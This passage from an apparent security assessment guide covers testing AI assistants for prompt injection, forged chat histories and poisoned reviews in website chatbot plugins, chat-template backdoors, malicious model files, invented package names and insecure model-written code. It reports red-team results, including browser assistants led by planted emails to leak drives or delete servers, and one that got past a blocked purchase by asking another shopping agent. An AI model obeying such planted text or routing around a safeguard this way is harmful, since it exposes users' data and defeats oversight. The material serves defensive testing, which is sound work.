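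Tokens that expire quickly reduce this work. PyPI recommends that developers publish with tokens that last only minutes, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. The TanStack attackers got around this by creating and using such a token during the build. An integration's token should therefore also have narrow permissions, so a thief can do little before it expires.

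## Testing for prompt injection through integrations

Code reviews and pinned versions protect against software that someone has tampered with. But an untampered assistant can still follow instructions in an email it reads. An assessor can't tell from the source code whether it will, because the result depends on the model, the wording of the email and how the host presents the email to the model. The assessor has to place instructions where an outsider could, give the assistant ordinary work, and record what it does.

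### Choosing a harmful outcome and tracing the content

The test starts from a specific harm. Almost any assistant will sometimes obey a stray instruction, so "it can be injected" is too vague to guide a decision. For the hypothetical mail-and-web assistant, a better test is whether text from the mailbox reaches an address the user never named, because the assessor can check a log for it. Other candidates are in the capability table, since an outsider might want to trigger anything marked "yes" under sending data or changing things.

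The assessor then lists the outside content that can be in the context when the assistant can cause that harm. Trail of Bits treats each tool in a browser agent as a data transfer between trust zones, and counts any untrusted route into the chat context as an injection path. Anthropic points out that these routes on a web page include embedded documents, advertisements and scripts that load later. In a mailbox, they include messages, attachments, calendar invitations and quoted replies.

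Before the trials begin, each route needs a quick check that it delivers content to the model. The assessor puts a unique nonsense word in the content, asks the assistant a normal question, and looks for the word in the host's record of what it sent to the model. If the word is missing, an instruction in the same place would not have reached the model either, so its failure would not be evidence of the assistant's resistance.

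### Placing markers and running the trials

The test instruction, or *marker*, should call for a harmless action of the same kind as the harmful action being tested for. To test for mail theft, for example, the marker can be an instruction to send a fixed phrase to a second test mailbox. An instruction to include an odd word in the answer is easier to set up, but it doesn't test whether outside text can trigger the send function.

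In each trial, the tester opens a new session and asks the assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary of today's mail, without mentioning the marker. The tester clears saved notes and memory between trials, because a marker the assistant stored in one trial could affect the next. The trials should run in test accounts with invented data, and with the permission of whoever runs the service.

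Every defence needs trials under four conditions:

| | Ordinary content | Content with a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Defence off | Normal usefulness | Attack success rate without the defence |
| Defence on | What the defence costs | Attack success rate with the defence |

If the product has several defences, the tester should switch them on one at a time and then all together, because two filters that each stop half the attacks may stop the same attacks.

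An assistant's final answer is a poor record of what it did. It can send the message and then give the user a normal summary, or it can quote the marker as suspicious and do nothing. The tester should therefore log every tool call with its arguments, the network traffic and any changes to stored data. It also helps to count requested actions separately from completed ones. If the model generates a request to send the message in 20 of 100 trials and the host blocks all 20, no harm results, but the product's safety depends entirely on the host's check. Anyone who later loosens that check needs to know this.

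The test needs trials with ordinary content because an assistant that refused to read any mail would have an attack success rate of zero. Some of that content should contain harmless instructions, such as a colleague asking for a document by Friday, since a crude filter is likely to block those too.

### How many trials are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result still allows, at 95% confidence:

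p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Trials with no success | Rate the result still allows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three hundred trials without a success are still consistent with a success rate of about 1%, which may be enough for an attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 1% rate and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

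Repeated attack attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it was operating a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would pass 99% within 25 attempts. It stayed lower because some scenarios were easy to break and others resisted all 200 attempts. This calculation works for one attack with a steady success rate, but it overstates the danger when applied to an average over easy and hard cases.

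Repeated trials with the same email are also not independent, so three hundred of them give good evidence about that email but little about others. Testing sixty different emails five times each would be a better use of the same effort. The tester should report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of emails that succeeded at least once. Using different emails matters even more when the application runs its model at a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how much answers vary, because repeated trials then produce nearly the same answer.

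Comparing two conditions takes more trials than people tend to expect. If attacks succeed in 30 of 300 independent trials without a defence and in 15 of 300 with it, the best estimate is that the defence lowers the success rate by five percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about one point to nine.

### How website plugins weaken a model's own protection

Each message in a conversation with a model has a role label. *System* messages carry the developer's instructions, *user* messages come from the person typing, *assistant* messages hold the model's earlier answers, and *tool* messages hold search results and other retrieved text. Model providers train models to give system messages the most authority and tool messages the least, a scheme called the *instruction hierarchy*. This training relies on the software around the model to label messages correctly.

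Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined how 17 website chatbot plugins handle prompt injection. Seven were for WordPress and ten worked on any site. The researchers found code from these plugins on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 web archive, and on 17,474 by April 2025. They visited 200 of these sites and found a working chatbot on 125. A common fault among the rest was that the owner had used up their OpenAI quota.

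Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 of the sites, accepted a forged conversation history. These plugins keep the conversation in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with each new message, and the server never checks that it is genuine. A visitor can therefore add answers the chatbot never gave and, in seven of the eight plugins, system messages the developer never wrote. None of the eight showed the site's owner any sign of the forgery.

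The researchers tried this on 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin. A plain request for the chatbot's system instructions worked on 1% of them. A forged message worked on 56% with the system label and 55% with the assistant label. Together, the two methods got instructions from 219 chatbots, or 73%. Of the recovered instructions, 97% required the chatbot to turn away questions outside its job.

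They then built a simulated shop assistant and ran controlled tests on eleven models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2024 and 2025. In each test, they tried to get the chatbot to reveal its system instructions, write unrelated code, or misuse a tool that posts staff notifications on Slack. The basic instructions gave the chatbot its sales role and few limits. The hardened version told it to refuse unrelated tasks, and a stricter one also banned coding by name. The table gives the average share of runs in which the attack worked.

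| Goal | Instructions | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal instructions | Basic | 54% | 41% | 28% |
| | Hardened | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| | Coding banned | 60% | 42% | 1% |
| Write unrelated code | Basic | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| | Hardened | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| | Coding banned | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Basic | 30% | 48% | 37% |
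| | Hardened | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| | Coding banned | 60% | 71% | 37% |

Overall, Kaya and colleagues report that forgery makes attacks 3 to 8 times as effective, but the multiple depends heavily on the goal. With basic instructions, a forged assistant message was about six times as effective as an ordinary one at getting code written. It never doubled the success rate for the notification tool, because ordinary messages already worked so often there. Models also varied widely around the 37% average. Four of the eleven misused the tool in every run, and most of the others almost never did.

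Hardened instructions stopped ordinary users from getting chatbots to write code, but forged messages partly undid this. Hardening didn't reduce misuse of the notification tool and sometimes increased it. With a forged assistant message, GPT-4o misused the tool in none of ten runs under basic instructions and in seven of ten under hardened ones. An assessor who tests only whether a shop's chatbot will write code could miss this problem and conclude that the instructions are sound.

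The researchers ran each combination of model, instructions and role only ten times, so a score of zero is still consistent with a true rate of up to 26%. They also wrote simple attacks, choosing the best of five versions for each goal. The models are now old, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current ones. However, switching to a newer model doesn't add the check that is missing from the plugin.

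### Customer reviews as instructions

Fifteen of the 17 plugins can copy text from the website so the chatbot can answer questions about its products. Their scrapers take all the visible text, which mixes the shop's own descriptions with visitors' reviews and comments. A hostile review can then stay in the chatbot's knowledge base and affect every customer who asks about that product. Only two of the 15 show the owner which text the chatbot retrieved.

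To find out how often this happens, Kaya and colleagues asked the chatbots of 100 randomly chosen online shops about existing reviews, without planting anything. Thirty-six of the shops displayed reviews on their product pages, and 13 of those shops' chatbots repeated details from them. The estimate that about 13% of shops are already exposed comes from this test, though 13 out of 36 is the more relevant figure for a shop that displays reviews. The 13% estimate may not hold for other plugins, because all 100 shops used the same one, and the sample size gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 21%. The estimate may also be too low, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

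Retrieved text belongs in a tool message, where the model gives it the least authority. Seven plugins put it in a system message instead, which presents a stranger's review as the developer's instructions. The researchers measured the effect in their simulated shop, where a customer asked about a water bottle and a planted review contained instructions for the chatbot to search the web for a competitor's product and show the results.

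When the software put the review in a tool message, the attack worked in 6% to 13% of runs on average, depending on the instructions and formatting. When it appended the review to the system instructions, the attack worked in 28% to 41%. Some of the more capable models showed the largest difference. Under basic instructions, OpenAI's o4-mini carried out the attack in all ten runs with the review appended to its system instructions and in none with the review in a tool message. Claude Sonnet 4 carried it out in nine of ten runs with the review appended and in one of ten with the review in a tool message. These models follow system instructions well, which makes them more vulnerable when a stranger can add text to those instructions.

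The true rates may be higher, because the researchers counted a success only if the chatbot both ran the search and showed the customer the resulting links.

They also tested a common defence, wrapping retrieved text in tags that mark it as data. This helped OpenAI's models in most conditions. But when the software put the text in an assistant message, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the review's instructions in eight or nine runs out of ten with the tags and never without them, so the defence needs to be tested again on each new model.

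### Repairing the plugins

A plugin can prevent forged histories by keeping the conversation on the server. If the history has to stay in the browser, the server can sign each message with a secret key and reject any message without a valid signature. To test for the flaw, an assessor adds a harmless fake answer from the chatbot to the history, sends it to the server, and asks the chatbot what it said earlier. The server should reject the history or ignore the addition.

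For reviews, the plugin should leave out visitors' text, or at least put all retrieved text in tool messages. Kaya and colleagues wrote a program that finds the parts of a page where visitors post. On three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm, for about five cents a page. They also had a model add rules to the tools' instructions, such as to use only the channel and topics the developer had set. These rules lowered attack success by 40% to 75%. A developer who adopts such rules should check that the tools still work for ordinary customers.

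The researchers reported the forged-history flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most popular one had moved the history to its own server, a fix that covered about half of the affected sites. Another replied that some customers' workflows depend on changing messages, and only added a warning to the log. The researchers also reported the problem with reviews to the makers of the two most popular plugins, but neither had fixed it when the study appeared.

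The need for repairs grew when these chatbots gained tools. The most popular plugin added tool support in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots with tools switched on. Forty-two of these had tools written by the site's developer, and leaked descriptions suggested that some of those tools could look up orders or recover passwords.

### Applications that do work outside their purpose

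If a chatbot accepts any request, people can misuse it without prompt injection, and its owner pays for every answer. In a study for the NDSS security conference, Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested whether 199 popular applications on four platforms kept to their stated purpose. They found that 178 of them (89%) could do tasks from more than 15 unrelated scenarios or could do malicious tasks.

That figure counts both a writing assistant that also answers cookery questions and one that helps a criminal, so it measures how loosely applications are restricted more than how dangerous they are. More seriously, 17 applications carried out malicious tasks on the first request, before the researchers tried any rewording to get around a refusal.

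Zhang and colleagues also found that applications with better-written instructions were more robust. Kaya's team changed only the instructions and saw the same effect on unrelated coding. This makes it more likely that the instructions themselves improve robustness, rather than that careful developers also do other things well.

Before starting the injection trials, an assessor can check whether the application accepts requests outside its purpose by sending it a few dozen plain ones. If it does, tighter instructions and a spending limit will help limit such use, but they will not protect the application's tools.

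### Leaks through mail, calendars and web pages

Workplace assistants can read far more data than a shop's chatbot, and they sometimes leak it even when the user makes no mistake. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider use indirect injection to extract data with no action by the user. A test should therefore include messages that the user never opens and questions unrelated to those messages.

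Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that the security firm Zenity demonstrated indirect injection against five browser assistants at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. These attacks arrived in content the assistants read, unlike the commands that other browser extensions can send to an assistant.

| Assistant | What happened in the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | After a request to summarise the inbox, an email led it to send out mail and share the user's whole Google Drive |
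| Perplexity Comet | A calendar invitation led it to local files and an unlocked password manager |
| ChatGPT Atlas | A link under a social media post led it to send phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp account |
| Gemini in Chrome | It deleted live servers in the user's cloud account |
| Copilot in Edge | It corrupted a database |

Claude did this even in the mode where it asks before acting, so testers should run their trials with approvals switched on and check what each request shows the user. When OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, Atlas asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order. A tester who logged only blocked actions would have counted this as a successful defence. Zenity also planted false entries in the browsing history, which assistants later accepted as facts about the user. The entries stay until someone deletes them, so a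 trial may need a second session days later to reveal the harm.

Zenity had warned all five companies. Some released patches, and others said the behaviour was intended. After Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, Zenity got around the fix twice, so an assessor retesting a repair should vary the attack, not just repeat the original. OpenAI closed Atlas on August 9, and the other four products remain. The demonstrations show that these outcomes were possible, but Notebookcheck doesn't report the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

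### Why fixed attack sets understate the risk

A fixed set of test attacks is convenient because every product faces the same ones, but it gets easier over time as developers train new models to resist known attacks. It also omits the reworded attacks that a real attacker would try after failing. OpenAI reports that its latest models had reached the ceiling of the commonly used robustness tests, yet its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find injections.

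Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's safety tests of that model, shows that the success rate of prompt injection, and even which of two models appears more resistant, can depend on the attacker used in the test. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 2.68% on Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same scenarios and the same two models, this attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 90.93% on Opus 5.

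Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios, which real attackers usually can't do. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that someone notices. These are fair reasons not to read 57% as a forecast. But attackers can practise on any product they can buy, and if an organisation uses a popular assistant with its default settings, that product will closely match the target.

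Even changing the attack set can alter the results. When Opus 5 came out, attackers had a 2.0% success rate against it after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The later test also let an older model answer some requests, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

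A small team can adapt by reading the failed trials, rewriting the markers, and trying again for a set number of rounds. It should hold back some scenarios until the end. If the team adjusts a filter until every known marker fails, it needs unseen markers to test whether the filter stops anything else.

### Attack success rates in 2026

The figures below are for indirect injection unless the table lists another kind. The results for Claude come from Anthropic, which used Gray Swan's attacks for everything except browser use. *Probes* are filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and *auto mode* adds a second filter that can block risky tool calls.

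| Model and task | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | Fixed attacks, no probes | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |
| Opus 5, mixed tasks | Same | 0.4% on one attempt, 4.8% within 15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, mixed tasks | Same attacks, public version | 9.2% within 15 attempts |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Stronger trained attacker | 56.87% of attempts, 12.80% with probes |
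| Opus 5, coding | Same | 90.93% of attempts, 18.21% with probes |
| Fable 5.1, using a computer's graphical interface | Trained attacker | 0.07% of attempts, with or without probes |
| Fable 5.1, browser use | Attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 2.64% of attempts, 0% with auto mode |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests, August | 3.77% indirect, about 0.05% direct |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests, October | 2.87% indirect, 0.01% direct |

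The GPT-5.6 results come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the GPT-6 Sol results from Cross. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to generate the direct attacks in the August test, which may partly explain the low 0.05% figure. The indirect figure is an average, so resistance may be weaker on some routes. In OpenAI's June tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score for resisting injections through connectors but only 0.910 out of 1 for function calling, according to NeuralTrust. For an application that calls its own functions, the lower score is the better basis for planning.

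The Gray Swan benchmark is the closest thing here to an independent comparison. Gray Swan built it with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers, using 1,804 attacks that had worked across many models. Most models from companies other than Anthropic had attack success rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. Anthropic left out models targeted in the competitions that produced the attacks, because those models tend to do worse on attacks tailored to them.

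The browser result looks the best but needs the most careful interpretation. No attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with auto mode on, but these were fixed attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model. Even for attacks of that kind, zero successes in 110 scenarios is consistent with up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios being breakable. Zenity's demonstrations don't contradict the result, because Zenity chose its own attacks and was free to keep changing them.

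Small differences in the table may be chance. In the graphical interface tests, attackers succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 and five times on Opus 5 with extended reasoning, and Anthropic treats the two as equal. Larger differences can disappear once safeguards are on. Without probes, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5, a far lower rate than on Fable 5.1. With probes, the rates were 15.76% on Sonnet 5 and 12.80% on Fable 5.1. Buyers should therefore compare products in the configuration they will use.

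Both companies have released newer models since these tests, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026). An assessor should look up the figures for the exact model in the product and check whether that model answers every request. In the stronger coding test, a safety filter passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups aren't directly comparable because the filter chose which requests to pass on, but someone who bought the product for Fable 5.1's resistance would often have been relying on Opus 4.8. The test log should record which model answered each trial.

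## Assessing the model and the software that serves it

A model can create a vulnerability even when nobody attacks the application around it. Its files may run code when they load, its answers may break the program that uses them, and its provider may replace it without notice. An assessor should therefore treat the model as a third-party component and list it in the bill of materials with the plugins and libraries.

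An organisation that uses an *open-weight* model downloads its *weights*, the numbers produced by training, and can inspect the files. One that uses a model through an API can check much less, because it sends text to a provider's servers and sees only the answers.

### Model files that run code

Many open-weight models come as Pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and each file is a small program that rebuilds the saved object. That program can call almost any Python function, so a malicious file can run commands as soon as someone loads it.

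Safer formats hold data instead of a program. Safetensors, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stores only the weights and some metadata. GGUF, a single-file format, is another common choice.

Pickle is still in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle-based models in 9.3% of them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found Pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. The difference doesn't show that Pickle use declined, because *PickleBall* counted repositories of every age.

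PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now by default calls only functions on a short approved list when it loads a model. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 Pickle-only repositories contained a model that this restricted loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restriction off to make their models load, so an assessor should check the loading code for that setting.

Scanners inspect a file without loading it, but they raise many false alarms. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25%. These included all 21 models in the sample that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. The researchers' scanner, DITTO, also considers how a file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The researchers built both DITTO and the benchmark,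 so DITTO may do less well on other models.

Loading a Safetensors file can still be risky, because the library that loads it can have flaws. Unit 42 found three libraries, published by NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple, that could run code named in a model's metadata. Two of them worked only with Safetensors files. All three now check the metadata against an approved list, and Unit 42 had seen no real attacks by December 2025. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* describes a similar flaw, CVE-2026-4372, in Hugging Face's library. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x when an optional package was installed, even if the user had told the library not to trust remote code. Version 5.3.0 fixed it.

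An assessor should check the version of the loading library as well as the file format, and should first load the model on an isolated machine without credentials or internet access. If the model exists only as a Pickle file, the assessor can convert it to Safetensors there and delete the original.

### Altered templates and weights

A *chat template* is a short program that runs with every request and arranges the developer's instructions, the user's message and earlier answers in the format the model learned in training. GGUF files include the template with the weights. Anyone who republishes a model can change the template without changing the weights.

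Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested templates that added hidden instructions whenever the user's message contained a certain phrase. Across 18 models, the phrase cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Without it, the models performed normally. The researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning, and the company had not committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

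The usual defences against prompt injection did little, because the hidden text never passes through the filters on user messages and tool results. One defence lowered the attack's success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but it also left the agent unable to do any ordinary work. Fogel and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their result when they say the attack bypassed every defence they tested.

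To check for tampering, an assessor can extract the template and compare it line by line with the one in the original publisher's repository. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical at scale because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, but an assessor checking a single model only has to ask for an explanation of each difference.

The assessor can check the weights by comparing the file's hash with the publisher's. This doesn't work for *quantized* models, which are compressed to run on smaller machines, because the conversion changes the file. Volunteers make many of these versions, but an organisation can avoid relying on them by converting the original weights itself.

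### Behaviour planted in training

Someone who controls part of a model's training can make it behave normally until a particular phrase appears. Fogel and colleagues list three ways to do this: poisoning the training data, editing the weights, and *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further. In one fine-tuning attack from earlier research, a trigger phrase made a model act as if the attacker's text came before the user's message.

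This is harder to find than an altered template, because nobody can read the weights like a program. A matching hash shows that the file is the publisher's, but the publisher may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find the behaviour unless a tester happens to use the right phrase. On one set of agent tasks, an attack using altered templates succeeded in at most 0.8% of cases without the phrase and in 69% with it on the most vulnerable model. Because this attack changed the template, the figures don't measure how well behaviour planted during training works.

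An assessor can ask who trained and fine-tuned the model and where the data came from. They should prefer the original publisher's version to an unknown person's fine-tune. A clean test result doesn't justify giving the model more authority, so the host still has to check the model's actions.

### Output that other programs execute

An application that pastes a model's answer into a database query, a shell command or a web page can fail even without an attacker. If a customer's name is O'Brien, the apostrophe may end the quoted text in a badly built query too early, and the database may treat the rest of the name as part of a command. A file name with a space or a semicolon can cause a similar problem in a shell.

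The fixes are the same as for SQL injection and tool servers. The application should keep values separate from commands and encode output before displaying it. When only a few answers are valid, such as the names of certain actions, it should reject any others.

To test this, the tester replaces the model with a *stub*, a small program that returns prepared answers with apostrophes, semicolons, harmless HTML tags, very long text and missing fields. The application should treat these as plain data or reject them. The stub returns the same answers every time, so the test gives a clear pass or fail, and the result still holds if the model changes.

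### Invented package names

Models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malware under one of these names and wait for a developer or coding agent to install it. This is called *slopsquatting*.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each in April 2026, and later checked the recommended packages against the PyPI and npm registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions named a package that didn't exist at the time. Commercial models in a 2024 study averaged 5.2%, so there has been little improvement. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several providers, although the registries block some of the names.

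Registrations are still rare. Only 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov also found that the models recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The study didn't test agents that look up packages before recommending them, and such agents may make fewer mistakes.

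*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a higher rate for coding models that run on a user's own machine. Its classifier labelled 179 of 823 package names (21.7%) as hallucinated. About half of those, or about 11% of all the names, were missing from PyPI, and the rest existed but had suspicious details. One existing package, `pil`, accounted for 36 of the flags. The real image library is called Pillow, so a developer who follows such a recommendation may install the wrong package.

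Checking that a package exists is not enough, because the attacker's package exists too. Coding agents should install packages only from an approved list, and a person should check the publisher and history of any new package before adding it to the list.

### Insecure code written by models

Models often write code that works but has security flaws. In 2025, Liu, Pan and colleagues tested this by asking nine models to write complete Chrome extensions (*When AI Takes the Wheel*, 2026). The researchers wrote 140 prompts from descriptions of extensions with known vulnerabilities, and ran each prompt up to 12 times on each model. The instructions asked for an extension that worked "correctly and securely" but gave no specific security requirements.

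A static analysis tool then looked for dangerous paths through the code, such as one that let an outside website read the user's cookies. The researchers checked 200 of the results by hand and found no false alarms and two missed flaws. They did not test whether the extensions worked or whether anyone could exploit the flaws.

The paper's headline figure, 18% to 50%, is the share of prompts that produced at least one flawed extension in 12 attempts. The share of extensions that were flawed, shown in the last column below, is much lower. It is the number of flawed extensions divided by the number the tool could analyse.

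| Model | Prompts with at least one flawed extension | Flawed extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 18.6% | 6.8% |
| o3-mini | 28.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.7% | 7.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.0% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.0% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 44.3% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.0% | 11.3% |

The paper may have swapped two of these figures, since its breakdown by type of extension lists 50% for DeepSeek-V3 and about 39% for Llama. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models did worse, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, had the lowest rates in both columns.

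The most common flaw exposed cookies, bookmarks, history or other stored data to code that should not have had access. To fix it, the developer has to check who sent each message before answering it. An assessor reviewing a model-written extension should start with the functions that receive messages from web pages and other extensions.

Newer models have the same weakness on harder tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task asked an agent, without mentioning security, to rewrite the affected function, file or larger part of a project. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether the original vulnerability had returned. The six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but even the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure on only 25.1%.

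The researchers chose difficult cases with a known vulnerability, so the result doesn't mean that three quarters of all model-written code is insecure. It also isn't directly comparable to the 2025 rates, because the tasks and scoring differed.

A one-sentence reminder to write secure code helped three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested:

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | With reminder |
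|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder takes almost no effort to add, so developers should use it. It did little for flaws that depend on an unwritten rule, such as which data to withhold or which addresses a server may fetch. Without the reminder, only 2.4% of the agents' attempts avoided the flaw that lets a server fetch forbidden addresses. The developer should state these rules in the request, and the assessor should test each one.

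Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 public web applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, an AI app builder. They found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the applications and rated about two thirds of the 1,186 flaws critical or high. They did not audit applications written by people for comparison, so the study shows that these applications need a review but not that AI made them less secure.

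An outsider can also tamper with the tools between a developer and a model to add flaws to the code the developer receives. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 21 people who had experience in programming and security, 17 of whom didn't notice the flaws. A review of a coding assistant should therefore cover its account settings and the browser extensions used with it, and the code needs security tests whichever model wrote it.

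### What an assessor can check through an API

| Question | With open weights | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Do the model's files run code when they load? | Check the format and the loading library, then load in isolation | The files stay with the provider, which carries this risk |
| Has someone altered the template? | Compare it with the publisher's | Ask the provider |
| Has someone altered the weights? | Compare hashes, or convert the originals | Use statistical tests if the same model is available to download |
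| Did training plant hidden behaviour? | No reliable test | No reliable test |
| Does the model invent packages or write insecure code? | Run trials | Run the same trials |
| Is it the same model as last week? | Compare the files and settings | Record the version name and repeat a regression test |
| Is the serving software secure? | Scan and test it | Ask the provider for evidence, and test any gateway of your own |

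A provider can change the model behind an API without changing the model's name. This may have happened during Churilov's experiment. `deepseek-chat` was supposed to refer to DeepSeek V3.2, but responses from the same period listed the model as `deepseek-v4-flash`. A dated version name is safer than a general one, and the application should log both the model name it requests and the one in each response.

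Even a model name that includes a date doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may change their hardware or software, or alter a model to block new attacks. It proposes regularly sending a fixed input and tracking the *log probabilities*, the scores the model gives to possible next words. This can reveal a small change before anyone notices it in the answers. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned these scores.

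If the weights are public, an assessor can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the API's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so the questions should look like normal traffic. A provider might also replace only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give, after allowing for legitimate differences in settings.

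These tests can't settle every case. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work that found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions. For most organisations, it matters more whether the application still works safely, and they can test that directly.

### A regression test for a model change

A regression test repeats the same tasks before and after a change. For the mail-and-web assistant, it could work like this:

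1. Record the model's version name, the system instructions, the tools and all settings. Change only the model.
2. Prepare about 300 tasks. Include ordinary mail and web work, requests the assistant should refuse, injection markers from earlier trials, and coding tasks if staff use it for code.
3. Score the tasks from tool logs and automatic checks wherever possible.
4. Run the current model twice to see how much the results vary without any change.
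5. Run the new model and compare the results task by task.
6. Block the change if the new model completes any harmful action that the old one did not. For ordinary tasks, set the acceptable loss in advance.

Comparing results task by task reveals more than comparing totals. Suppose 15 of the 300 tasks have different results, with 12 going from pass to fail and 3 from fail to pass. If these changes were due only to chance, each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of a decline, and someone should read the 12 new failures before approving the new model.

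The team should keep the old model available until the new one passes. If the team uses the model through an API, it should also run a smaller version of the test every week, because the provider may not announce a change. If the weekly results shift by more than the difference between the two runs of the old model, the team should repeat the full test.

### Serving software left open to the network

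An organisation that hosts its own model also has to secure the software that serves it. An *inference server*, such as Ollama or vLLM, loads the model and answers requests. The serving software also includes gateways, such as LiteLLM, and tools for building workflows and agents, such as ComfyUI and Dify, which connect models to data and other programs.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing the AI Agent* that individuals and small teams often install model-serving software and connect it directly to untrusted networks. If the software doesn't require a login, strangers can use the owner's expensive processors and may be able to copy or tamper with the models. Some workflow tools also let users run code, which could give a stranger control of the server. A badly configured server may also expose a settings file containing API keys.

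The researchers, who work at Tencent, built a testing tool called AI-Infra-Guard. They argue that no single kind of scan can cover a whole AI system, because different flaws need different evidence:

| Layer | Example of a flaw | Evidence needed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
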